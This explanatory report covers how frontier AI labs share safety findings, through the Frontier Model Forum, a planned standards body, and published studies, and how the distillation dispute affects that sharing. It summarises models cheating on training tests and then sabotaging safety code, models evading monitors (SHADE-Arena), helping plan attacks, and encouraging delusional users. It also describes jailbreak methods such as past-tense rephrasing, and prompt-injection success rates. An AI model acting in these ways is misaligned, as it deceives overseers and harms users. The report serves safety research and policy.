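In his advice to Congress, Meserole argued that building on trusted relationships would be faster and more effective than creating new institutions, and that channels should prioritise information people can act on over volume. He was advising on policy rather than defending the Forum's entry rules, but the same reasoning would support a small membership.

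He also asked for clearer guidance on what companies can share under antitrust and export control law. A Chinese applicant like Z.ai could meet all five published requirements and still be hard to admit if the members' lawyers didn't know what they could legally tell it.

Strict entry has a serious cost. A lab that has no published guidelines, and no review that could stop a release, is more likely than most to miss a danger in its own model. It therefore has more to gain from someone else's warning. It also fails the second and third requirements. The Forum's rules pick out companies that can be trusted with a finding, and those companies tend to need outside help less. (The argument has a limit, because a lab with no review process may not act on a warning when it gets one.)

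The confidentiality argument is also much stronger for some findings than for others. It is a good reason to keep a working jailbreak within a small group, but a poor one for keeping quiet about test machines with a live internet connection, which Anthropic described publicly without obvious harm. Because findings differ in sensitivity, a single standard of entry need not govern access to all of them. The Forum could keep its membership small and still send the less sensitive findings to companies it hasn't admitted, and it is planning a pilot with non-members.

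### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The proposed second body could widen access to warnings or become another closed group. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who called in July 2026 for an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful AI systems before their release. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

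Most of the detail comes from The Information's unnamed sources. A Chinese article by 李 (Li) on the financial news site Wallstreetcn, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, summarises that reporting at length. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted to set up a framework with the US government. The White House considered a public-private body and drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Stan adds that the draft order lacked support inside the administration. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

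Under the plan, the Authority would support outside testing of models before deployment, certify auditors, spell out how labs should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. The reporting rules matter most for warnings, but the published accounts leave out who would read the reports. Mistral or a student fine-tuner could learn from an incident at OpenAI if developers had to publish their reports. If the reports went only to the Authority and its members, outsiders would be no better off than they are with the Forum's private channel.

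The working group hadn't decided whether the Authority should run tests itself. Some members thought CAISI, the government's testing centre, lacked the resources to test increasingly complex models, and they wanted to add to the tests it already runs. The group also hadn't settled how the Authority and CAISI would divide the work.

According to 李, Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of assessments, though the Authority's standards could apply to them later if their models reached a capability threshold set by the Authority. This doesn't mean they were refused membership, and a small open-weight lab might be glad to avoid the work. Meta may well prefer to be left out too. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and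 wants each company to take responsibility for its own products.

How long the open-weight labs stayed out would depend on whether the threshold was fixed or moving. If the Authority fixed it at the level of the best closed model in January 2027, and the current lag held, the best open-weight model would reach it around the middle of that year. If the threshold rose with every new closed model, the open-weight labs might never reach it, even as their models became much more dangerous. The Forum's definition also moves, but it trails the leading models by a year, so the best open-weight models can meet it.

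Some people in the industry worry that the Authority would become a barrier to entry and exclude competitors, especially open-model developers, from writing the standards. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, had already accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who writes the rules and who gets to participate. Cohere competes with these labs, so he has an interest in who sets the rules. But the concern doesn't depend on his motives, because three companies are designing a body that would decide which of their rivals' models need testing.

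The Authority may turn out to be weaker than FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator it has been compared to. American law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them. Stan notes that reports hadn't set out the Authority's enforcement powers. Unless a law or a large customer required membership, a company that disliked the standards could decline to join. 李 reports that a person formerly involved with the Forum's work also doubted that a new organisation would solve much, since companies and policymakers sometimes create one in response to public worry.

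In early December 2026 the Authority was still best described as planned. Some aggregator sites have claimed that it formally launched, but no announcement from the three companies or report in a major news outlet seems to confirm this. Its leadership was unsettled when the plan became public in September. ETV Bharat reported that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser, to be chief executive, while 李 wrote that some people on the candidate lists hadn't been formally approached. According to CNA, the White House's statement on its 3 December meeting with AI companies covered the accord but didn't mention the Authority. This is only weak evidence that the Authority hadn't launched, since it isn't a government project.

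The accord may give xAI and Nvidia a forum to join, because its signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* suggests this commitment could be the most important part of the accord if it works as permission to cooperate under antitrust law. Such permission would be useful because a lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. But the accord is only 308 words long, and the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls for the industry to* (2026) reported in October that the administration had yet to explain how it would prevent harm in practice. The meetings could let OpenAI tell xAI and Nvidia about the next intrusion like the Medicare one. Mistral, Z.ai and Hugging Face haven't signed the accord, so they would have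 to learn of it some other way.

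## What members share and how much is published

Mistral, Z.ai and everyone else outside the Frontier Model Forum can read whatever its members publish. They miss only what members share privately with each other, or share with each other before publishing. If that is very little, the worry that safety warnings don't reach outsiders is mostly misplaced.

### The agreement of March 2025

On 28 March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it had spent about a year working out the scope and the legal protections with experts and lawyers from the member companies. The agreement covers three categories:

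- Vulnerabilities are flaws that undermine a model's safety, security or intended function. The Forum's examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, where someone plants harmful material in a model's training data.
- Threats are attempts to get into a frontier model without permission or to manipulate it. Members can share who the attackers are, how they got in, and technical traces that help others spot them.
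- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to develop a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

One discovery can produce information in all three categories. Suppose Microsoft's testers find that adding a certain sentence to a request gets several companies' models to explain how to grow a pathogen. The sentence is a vulnerability. If a criminal group is already using it, the group's accounts and internet addresses are information about a threat. If the explanations could help a trained biologist do real damage, the models have a capability of concern.

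In its May 2026 issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum lists nine things a member may do with the information it receives, all related to safety or security. For example, a company that learns of a jailbreak may test its own models against it or use it to generate data for training a model to refuse. Forwarding the jailbreak to a non-member isn't on the list. Google could therefore use another member's finding to make its next open-weight Gemma model safer, but might not be allowed to send the finding to people who are fine-tuning the current one. The Forum seems to have published only a summary of the terms, so the full agreement may allow more.

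### What members have exchanged

The Frontier Model Forum gave its first account of the results in its *Progress Update* on 16 February 2026. The Forum reports that members have shared information of the kinds the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and "enhanced safety protocols". A jailbreak repository is presumably a collection of prompts that get past safeguards, which a company can run against its own model to see which ones work.

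Members have also used the agreement to develop material on dual-use prompts, which are requests that could come from a legitimate researcher or an attacker, such as a question about how a virus enters human cells. The material includes guidance on how a model should respond and datasets for testing whether it does. This may be the most valuable item on the list for a small lab, which could apply it directly but would struggle to produce it without biologists and security specialists. The Forum said it hoped to tell the public more about this work later in 2026. It also wants to develop tools that would help the wider field but are "too sensitive to release publicly", and to share them with selected recipients.

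The Forum hasn't said how many findings its members have exchanged, how long a finding takes to arrive, or which companies contribute. Its May brief claims that sharing has led to concrete safety improvements at member firms, but it doesn't describe any. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of an index that compares AI companies' safety practices, says the details of how the agreement is implemented and used are unclear. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, likewise found very few public details about how the sharing works. Both predate the progress update, which contains no figures either. Members have good reason to keep a jailbreak confidential, but they could publish the number they exchanged in a year without revealing any of them, and outsiders could then tell how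 much the channel is used.

The best-known use of the channel is to detect distillation that breaks the companies' terms of service. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, a Bloomberg report carried by the Hindustan Times in April 2026, reported that the three companies were using the Forum for this purpose. OpenAI confirmed its participation, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. The companies have a commercial reason as well as the safety reason that Meserole gave Congress, since US officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs the American labs billions of dollars a year in profit. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of this kind of copying. Members therefore use the channel to share at least some information about outsiders that they would never want to send to those outsiders.

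### The argument that publication is enough

Some of what the Forum has passed between its members was already public. Before the agreement took effect, the Forum tested briefings based on members' publications, including several jailbreaks published by Anthropic and OpenAI's reports on people who misuse its models. It also helped notify researchers at the other companies. A researcher at Mistral who had read the same publications would have seen the same warnings and missed only a convenient summary and perhaps a chance to ask questions.

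Members also usually publish a system card when they release a major model, describing how they tested it and what they found. Every member has published a framework that treats advanced cyberattacks as a key risk, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). These frameworks set out which capabilities trigger extra safeguards. The Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) describes the safeguards that members use or are researching, along with their known limitations. When Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 available again in 2026, it published a detailed list of which harmful cyber uses the model's filters are and aren't designed to block.

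The Forum's draft scale for rating jailbreaks is public too. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS, which the software industry uses to score security flaws. The scale grades a jailbreak by how much capability it unlocks, how widely it works and how easily someone can use it. According to Kumari in *Explained*, the scale is meant to give developers a common measure of severity and help them decide which weaknesses need attention. An outsider can use it to rank jailbreaks but would still need to find them first.

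Nobody publishes a list of what they withhold, so the right-hand column of this table is partly inference:

| Category | What usually becomes public | What usually stays private |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Papers on types of attack, known limits of safeguards, severity scales | Collections of working prompts, attacks that nobody has fixed yet |
| Threats | Periodic reports on attackers and misuse | Current addresses and accounts, open investigations |
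| Capabilities of concern | System cards, risk thresholds, summaries of test results | Test questions with dangerous detail, results for unreleased models |

Near misses and negative results also often stay inside companies. The Forum argued in its May brief that many near misses will not meet the threshold for mandatory incident reports and that voluntary sharing is generally the better channel for them. Negative results include safeguards that a company tried and abandoned, and tests that turned out to measure the wrong thing. A company gains little from writing these up, but another lab could save weeks by knowing about them.

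What companies publish may also have too little detail to be useful. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or shows whether the developer softened or withheld bad findings. Their remedy is to give independent auditors access to confidential material, but the same gaps affect a developer trying to learn from someone else's system card. If the card reports that a model "showed limited ability" to plan a cyberattack, readers need to know which tools the model had and how many attempts it got to compare that result with their own.

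### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

The most detailed published example of two members sharing safety findings is an exercise OpenAI and Anthropic ran in the summer of 2025. Each company ran its in-house safety tests on the other's public models, and each published a report on 27 August. The companies relaxed some of the filters that normally surround the models, so the tests mostly measured how the models themselves behaved.

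Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's half of the exercise in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and ran the same tests on two Claude models for comparison. Their main tool was a Claude agent that invented difficult situations and held thousands of long conversations with the model under test. Another Claude model scored the results.

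OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with plainly harmful requests, such as planning an attack on a sporting event, if the instructions at the start of the conversation encouraged cooperation. A direct request was usually enough. OpenAI's o3 did as well as Anthropic's models or better on most of the tests. Models from both companies sometimes encouraged simulated users who seemed delusional, and Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did so especially often. Bowman and colleagues warn against taking the absolute scores seriously, because the scores depend on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting scenarios. Anthropic had also built its tools for Claude, which put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage in tasks that required using software.

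OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were very good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to talk them out of it. On tests for made-up facts, the models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, which avoided errors but made them less useful. To test jailbreaks, OpenAI disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways. Claude was most vulnerable to questions put in the past tense. It might refuse to explain how to do something harmful but answer a question about how people used to do it. OpenAI's automatic grader scored Claude slightly below o3 and o4-mini on this test, but staff who read the answers concluded that most of the difference came from the grader's mistakes.

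Anthropic did its testing in June and early July, so the public waited roughly seven to twelve weeks for its findings. The two companies exchanged results before publishing, so each learned about its own models' flaws before the public did. OpenAI released GPT-5, the replacement for GPT-4o, in early August, before anyone outside the two companies could read that GPT-4o would help plan an attack. OpenAI says GPT-5 improved on several of the weaknesses.

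The wait probably did little harm to other developers. A lab that read OpenAI's report could put its own test questions into the past tense and try them the same afternoon. It could also learn to read a sample of answers before trusting an automatic grader. Anthropic was also releasing some of its test materials, including SHADE-Arena, a benchmark that measures whether a model can complete a harmful side task without a monitoring system detecting it. A lab with enough computing power could run these on its own model.

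But a reader couldn't reproduce everything, because Anthropic removed the dangerous details from its examples. A lab could learn that GPT-4.1 had explained how to weaponise a pathogen, but couldn't read the explanation. Removing it was surely right for a public report, though it leaves other developers unable to judge how accurate or useful the answer was. Those developers also didn't have a skilled rival looking for problems in their own models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. Anthropic could test an open-weight lab's models without asking, but the lab would benefit only if Anthropic chose to spend the time and shared the results with it.

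Bowman and colleagues expect close coordination of this kind to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because it takes so much organising. They think releasing test materials openly could help more developers. This is good evidence that publication can get much of this information to outside developers, especially coming from a Forum member. But they also write that companies do a significant fraction of this research internally and either don't publish it or publish it after long delays. Outsiders can use the published research but have no way of knowing how much remains unpublished.

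### Anthropic's study of learned cheating

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al.), a warning Anthropic published in November 2025, examines what happens when a model learns to cheat on its training tasks.

The researchers started with a model that had been through general training and gave it additional documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. For instance, a program can quit early with a signal that the testing software treats as success. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results that score well. They chose tasks from Anthropic's real training programme that they knew were open to such tricks.

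At about the point when the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and reasoning about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Standard safety training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved in some agentic tasks.

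One surprisingly easy remedy, which the researchers call inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but the cheating no longer spread to other behaviour. A plausible explanation is that a model learns to break rules in general when it cheats against instructions, but learns only a trick for passing tests when it has permission.

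The 12% figure is weak evidence of how often ordinary training would go wrong, because the researchers planted the knowledge of cheating and chose vulnerable tasks. The delay before publication is also hard to establish, because the experiments seem to have no public date. When Anthropic published, it said it had already begun using inoculation prompting to train Claude, so it had known about the problem long enough to change its own practice.

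An outside developer that trains models with reinforcement learning could act on this study straight away. It could add a sentence to the training instructions, which takes almost no effort, and watch for cheating and other misbehaviour rising together. It couldn't repeat the exact experiment, because Anthropic hasn't released the model or the training tasks, and it wouldn't learn how often the same thing happened during normal work on Claude. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a model on a few thousand examples, without any rewards, would have less use for the remedy.

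Outsiders can't easily tell which labs have adopted inoculation prompting. Gray Swan (2026) publishes reward hacking rates for many models, but the technique only stops reward hacking from spreading to other behavior, so a lab could use it successfully and still score badly.

This finding also doesn't fit neatly into the Forum's three categories. The examples of vulnerabilities all involve attackers, and the concerning capabilities are things a model can do, whereas this study is about what a model becomes inclined to do. Members might share such a finding under a broad reading of the agreement. Because the study was published, it was available to them and everyone else whether or not the agreement covered it.

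### Where publication can replace membership

For basic jailbreaks, published research is a good substitute for what members share. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes how FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biological weapons. FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

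A lab without access to the Forum's repositories could therefore find many of its worst weaknesses using public techniques and a few hundred dollars. Google's models had such weaknesses despite its membership. The same search failed against the two strongest models, so a jailbreak that defeats them probably relies on something newer. A member would have good reason to report that jailbreak privately, and outsiders might hear of it only after a fix, or never. Independent researchers can't reliably warn outside labs either. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks.

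An outsider can also learn from public testing about weaknesses in its own model that other companies' private findings may not cover. Gray Swan's tracker includes prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was compromised within 15 attacks 94.3% of the time, compared with 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to iAfrica.

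Publishing information about threats works badly, because attackers can change accounts and addresses long before a periodic report comes out. This probably matters most to xAI, which has a closed model and many user accounts to defend. An open-weight lab has less to lose, since nobody needs to break in to get a model that anyone can download, but it may still run a paid service and has unreleased models to protect.

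A follower can usually learn from a system card which capabilities of concern to look for. The developer normally publishes the card when it releases the model, so a lab in Paris or Beijing has some months to prepare, going by AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking skills. This doesn't help with models that a company uses internally and never releases, like the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Measuring a biological risk is also much harder than learning that it exists. A small lab needs good test questions and someone qualified to judge the answers. Membership has a real advantage here, because the Forum's datasets on dual-use prompts might supply part of what the lab needs.

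Publication spreads lessons about training and testing better than membership does. Anthropic's study of cheating and its July 2026 post about test machines with a live internet connection gave other developers steps they could take immediately, whether or not they belonged to a safety body. But publication depends on the company deciding to write the lesson up. Google kept quiet for weeks about the three companies whose systems Gemini had entered, and there is no public evidence that it told the other Forum members. A lab that joined the Forum might still not hear about the next near miss of that kind.

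## Distrust between members and outsiders

Forum members have better reasons for withholding some findings than the one Google gave for keeping its incidents quiet. A finding may help attackers, reveal how a company trains its models, or cause legal trouble if the company shares it with competitors. Outsiders often doubt members' motives for the warnings they do publish. Since early 2026, a dispute over copied models has made both sides warier.

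### Findings that could help attackers

An information hazard is true information that could help someone cause harm if it spread, such as a working jailbreak. The more developers a Forum member tells about a jailbreak, the more likely it is to leak, and a leaked jailbreak would keep working against copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Telling an open-weight developer therefore carries much the same risk as telling a closed one but does less good. If the jailbreak unlocks help with biological weapons, the member may well be right to stay silent.

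Staying silent about a capability gains less time, because other developers reach it independently. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. Anthropic limited access to give trusted defenders a head start, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The head start ended after about four months, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August for anyone to download. On a test of attacks against Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.

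Anthropic published its warning about GLM-5.3 on 29 September. The warning was an information hazard because criminals could learn from it that a free model could write working attacks and had weak safeguards. But CAISI had published an assessment twelve days earlier, so attackers who follow the news already knew about the capability.

A member can also describe a danger without explaining how to reproduce it. If Anthropic tells a small lab that models of a certain strength can now attack browsers, the lab knows to test for this before its next release, and an attacker learns very little. The lab then has to find the details itself, which takes little effort for ordinary jailbreaks, as FAR.AI's searches showed, but may be impossible for a rarer flaw. In that case, withholding the details harms the people who use the lab's model.

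### What a finding reveals about a model

A detailed safety finding can also reveal how a company builds its models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists what the company believes rival labs were trying to extract from Claude, and safety researchers produce some of the same material. For instance, DeepSeek allegedly had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria so that the grades could serve as rewards in training. A good safety test also consists of tasks and a way of grading them, so a company that shares a complete test of hacking skill may be giving a competitor months of expensive work and material for training a model to hack.

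A company can often share the lesson from a finding while keeping the underlying material private, as Anthropic did with its study of learned cheating. When a company says that sharing a finding would expose a valuable training method, outsiders can't check whether that is true or whether the finding would only embarrass the company.

Some outsiders are also less persuaded by the argument because they publish much of what members keep private. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's corporate business, says the company publishes its core techniques and papers, according to 聯合新聞網's *Kimi K3遭控蒸餾Claude 月之暗面：性能源自三大自研技術*.

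### The legal risk of talking to competitors

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Felstead identifies four antitrust risks in AI safety cooperation: companies might limit their output, fix prices, divide up the market or exchange commercially sensitive information. Felstead argues that the possibility of a case can deter companies from cooperating, even if the fear has no good legal basis. Anthropic asked the US government in 2024 for guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation the law allows.

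Antitrust fears seem to limit what members share. People familiar with the Forum's work on distillation told Bloomberg that companies were sharing only limited information because they weren't sure what antitrust guidance permitted, according to the Hindustan Times. Members have a greater commercial interest in this exchange than in any other. If lawyers slow it down among three companies, they would probably slow down a channel with thirty companies in ten countries even more. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) concludes that developers need an intermediary, either the government or a private body, because sharing directly risks breaking the law.

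The risk under competition law depends heavily on what the companies share. An agreement to delay releases would limit output, and a lawsuit already accuses several labs of something similar. A notice telling other developers to check their test machines for a live internet connection contains no prices or product plans and asks for nothing in return. Sending it to everyone is probably safer than sending it to five large competitors, since nobody gains an advantage from being on the list. Competition law is therefore a poor reason to keep one-way warnings from outsiders, though it is a good reason to be careful about joint decisions.

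### The distillation dispute

Labs routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. The American companies object when competitors distill their models against their terms of service, often through fake accounts. Their suspicions go back to January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a strong reasoning model. Microsoft and OpenAI investigated whether DeepSeek had improperly taken large amounts of data from OpenAI's models to build it.

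In February 2026 OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs, according to a summary by Just Security. DeepSeek hadn't commented publicly on this by 23 February, when Liu (2026) reported in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* that Anthropic had just accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic, which doesn't sell Claude in China, said it had traced the accounts through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It said some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

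Bloomberg's report on the Forum followed in April. In June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). Another Anthropic report, in September, also covered Z.ai, Xiaomi and SenseTime (Infobae, 2026, *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto*). In it, Anthropic made a new kind of allegation, that Moonshot had forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from Moonshot's model, Kimi (Free Press Journal, *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*). On 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling its models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

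All the numbers in this table are Anthropic's claims. The columns cover different periods, so they don't show how quickly the activity grew.

| Lab | Exchanges claimed in February | Exchanges claimed in September | The lab's public answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July | None found |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July | Denies that its K3 model is a distilled copy |
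| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total reported | None found |
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July | None found |
| Z.ai | Not named | Over 3.4 million, June and July | None found |

Moonshot has given the fullest reply. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that on 21 July, a few days after Kimi K3's launch, Huang denied that it was a distilled copy of an existing model and credited its performance to an original design. A White House adviser nevertheless accused Moonshot the next day of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to train a frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes him joking that this was "Guinness World Record stuff".

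Xian's point is a good argument against the idea that K3 is mainly a copy of Fable, but it doesn't cover older Claude models, and Anthropic's count of Moonshot's exchanges starts in May. Huang's denial is about why K3 performs well, and Moonshot could be right about that and still have used fake accounts. Dean Ball, apparently the same Ball who proposed an intermediary, also accepted that distillation couldn't explain K3's performance. This carries some weight because he had a senior job at OpenAI by then, and OpenAI had little to gain from the admission.

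A little evidence comes from outside the accusing companies. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, analysed K3's responses and found that it identified itself as Claude in a significant share of them. That suggests K3 learned from text Claude had written. It doesn't show how Moonshot got the text, and some of it could have come from conversations people had posted online.

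The other accused labs have said much less. The Associated Press's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai didn't immediately respond to questions about similar accusations from US security agencies in September. China's commerce ministry called those claims groundless and described distillation as common practice. The ministry's response addresses the charge of distilling, but not the charge of using fake accounts to do it.

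### How the dispute affects warnings

Anthropic said in its February post that it was sharing technical indicators (traces that help others recognise the same activity) with other AI labs, cloud providers and the authorities. Bloomberg's report shows that companies now also share such information through the Forum. The Forum, which might warn Z.ai about a dangerous flaw, is therefore also helping Z.ai's competitors detect and block Z.ai's accounts.

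If the Forum sent Z.ai a sincere warning about agents that break into websites, Z.ai's engineers could get useful help only by explaining which of their models were affected and what they had found in their logs. They might reasonably fear that their answers would reach Anthropic's investigators or the US government. Their safest course would be to read the warning and not reply, and the Forum would then never learn whether they had understood it.

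Members have reasons to be careful too. Infobae reports that Anthropic believes Moonshot found a way around the protections that hide Claude's reasoning. OpenAI and Google would want to know the details, because their own models may have the same weakness. Anthropic can't be expected to tell Moonshot how it detected the method. But a security team that has spent months blocking Moonshot's accounts probably also won't think to write to Moonshot about unrelated matters, such as an agent that broke into a Medicare portal.

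If distilled models tend to lose the original's safeguards, as Anthropic says, the labs it accuses of distilling Claude need warnings about dangerous abilities more than most developers do. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and could see that the campaign focused on coding and tool use. So a member can sometimes tell which abilities an outsider's next model is likely to have. The responses Anthropic listed were better detection, sharing indicators, stricter account checks and ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for copying. Yet none involved telling MiniMax which safeguards its model would need. An unsafe model could harm people who had no part in the dispute, though it may be too much to ask a company to help a lab it accuses of theft.

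The dispute sets only some outsiders against the Forum. Mistral and Hugging Face aren't among the accused. xAI may have a reason to cooperate with members, since the US agencies listed Grok among the models that Chinese developers had copied, according to AP. Nobody has accused startups that fine-tune GLM either, but they depend on Z.ai to pass warnings along and would miss them if members stopped talking to Z.ai.

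Anthropic's September report also contained a warning that such startups could use. If Moonshot and DeepSeek did forward customers' requests to Claude, companies using those services sent data to Anthropic without knowing it. Free Press Journal reports that the forwarded traffic included working login details for a Russian government database. A startup that sends client files through Kimi's online service has good reason to ask where they go. It could avoid the problem by running the weights on its own machines. But startups can't easily check Anthropic's claim, and Anthropic competes with Moonshot.

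### Why outsiders suspect the closed labs

Closed labs lose customers when a strong model is available for free. 李 reports that when Ball criticised K3, he said open-weight models reduce the commercial returns on frontier models and called them a force for slowing AI down. In his 2025 paper, Ball had written that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the added risks, though this could change. An open-weight developer who has heard the commercial complaint may suspect that the next safety warning is the same complaint in different words.

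*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who told the Global Times that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". Neither he nor the newspaper is a neutral source, because the Chinese state owns the Global Times and Anthropic later accused SenseTime itself. But Shen found AI experts who called the US government's accusations against Moonshot "political" and "reckless". *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of distilling Claude*, in the Indian Express, reports that Elon Musk, whose company competes with Anthropic, said Anthropic was itself "guilty" of taking data to train its models. Even if Musk is right, what Anthropic said about the fake accounts could still be true, but his remark helps explain why the accusations won Anthropic little sympathy.

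Anthropic made the suspicion easier to hold by mixing its safety concerns with policy demands. In its February post, it argued that releasing distilled models openly would multiply the danger and that the copying strengthened the case for restricting exports of advanced chips to China. A researcher in Beijing who read the post for its safety content would also have found an argument for restricting her lab's supply of chips.

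In July 2026, companies including Cisco, Dell, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia defended open weights in an open letter (Linux Foundation, *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI*, 2026). The letter calls for a stronger open ecosystem, rather than prohibition, in response to the real risks of open weights. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software and also signed, accepts that nobody controls weights once they are released and that modified versions can be hard to trace. But it argues that closed systems can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. Its best evidence is the attack on Hugging Face, whose staff could analyse the intrusion only with an open model. The foundation also asks policymakers not to treat all distillation as misappropriation.

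Meta and Microsoft belong to the Forum, so not all of its members want to restrict open models. The letter's signatories also have commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips and Dell sells servers to the people who run these models.

Anthropic answers this suspicion by saying that it is concerned about missing safeguards. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders, but object that Z.ai released it without meaningful protection against misuse. This answer is less reassuring because safeguards on a downloadable model don't last. Kumari reports that, in Anthropic's own tests, someone with the weights could weaken GLM-5.3's refusals while keeping most of its normal abilities. A developer could fairly ask whether Anthropic would accept any open release of a model this good at hacking. The warning also met some scepticism in the press. Ahmed (2026), in *Anthropic claims popular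 Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, pointed out that Anthropic sells closed models and was considering a stock market listing.

### What more evidence could settle

Anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.3 and check Anthropic's claims about what it can do. CAISI had already found it to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Z.ai may not trust CAISI, an American government institute, but it can run its own tests and publish the results.

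The charge of using fake accounts is harder to check because Anthropic holds the logs. An auditor acceptable to both companies could examine a sample of them without publishing customers' data, and Moonshot could show the auditor where K3's training data came from. Neither step would be easy to arrange, but both could sway someone who is sincerely undecided.

No audit can remove the conflict of interest. Anthropic could lose customers to GLM-5.3 whether or not the model is dangerous, so even an accurate warning could help its sales. Z.ai benefits if its customers dismiss such a warning as an attempt to protect Anthropic's market.

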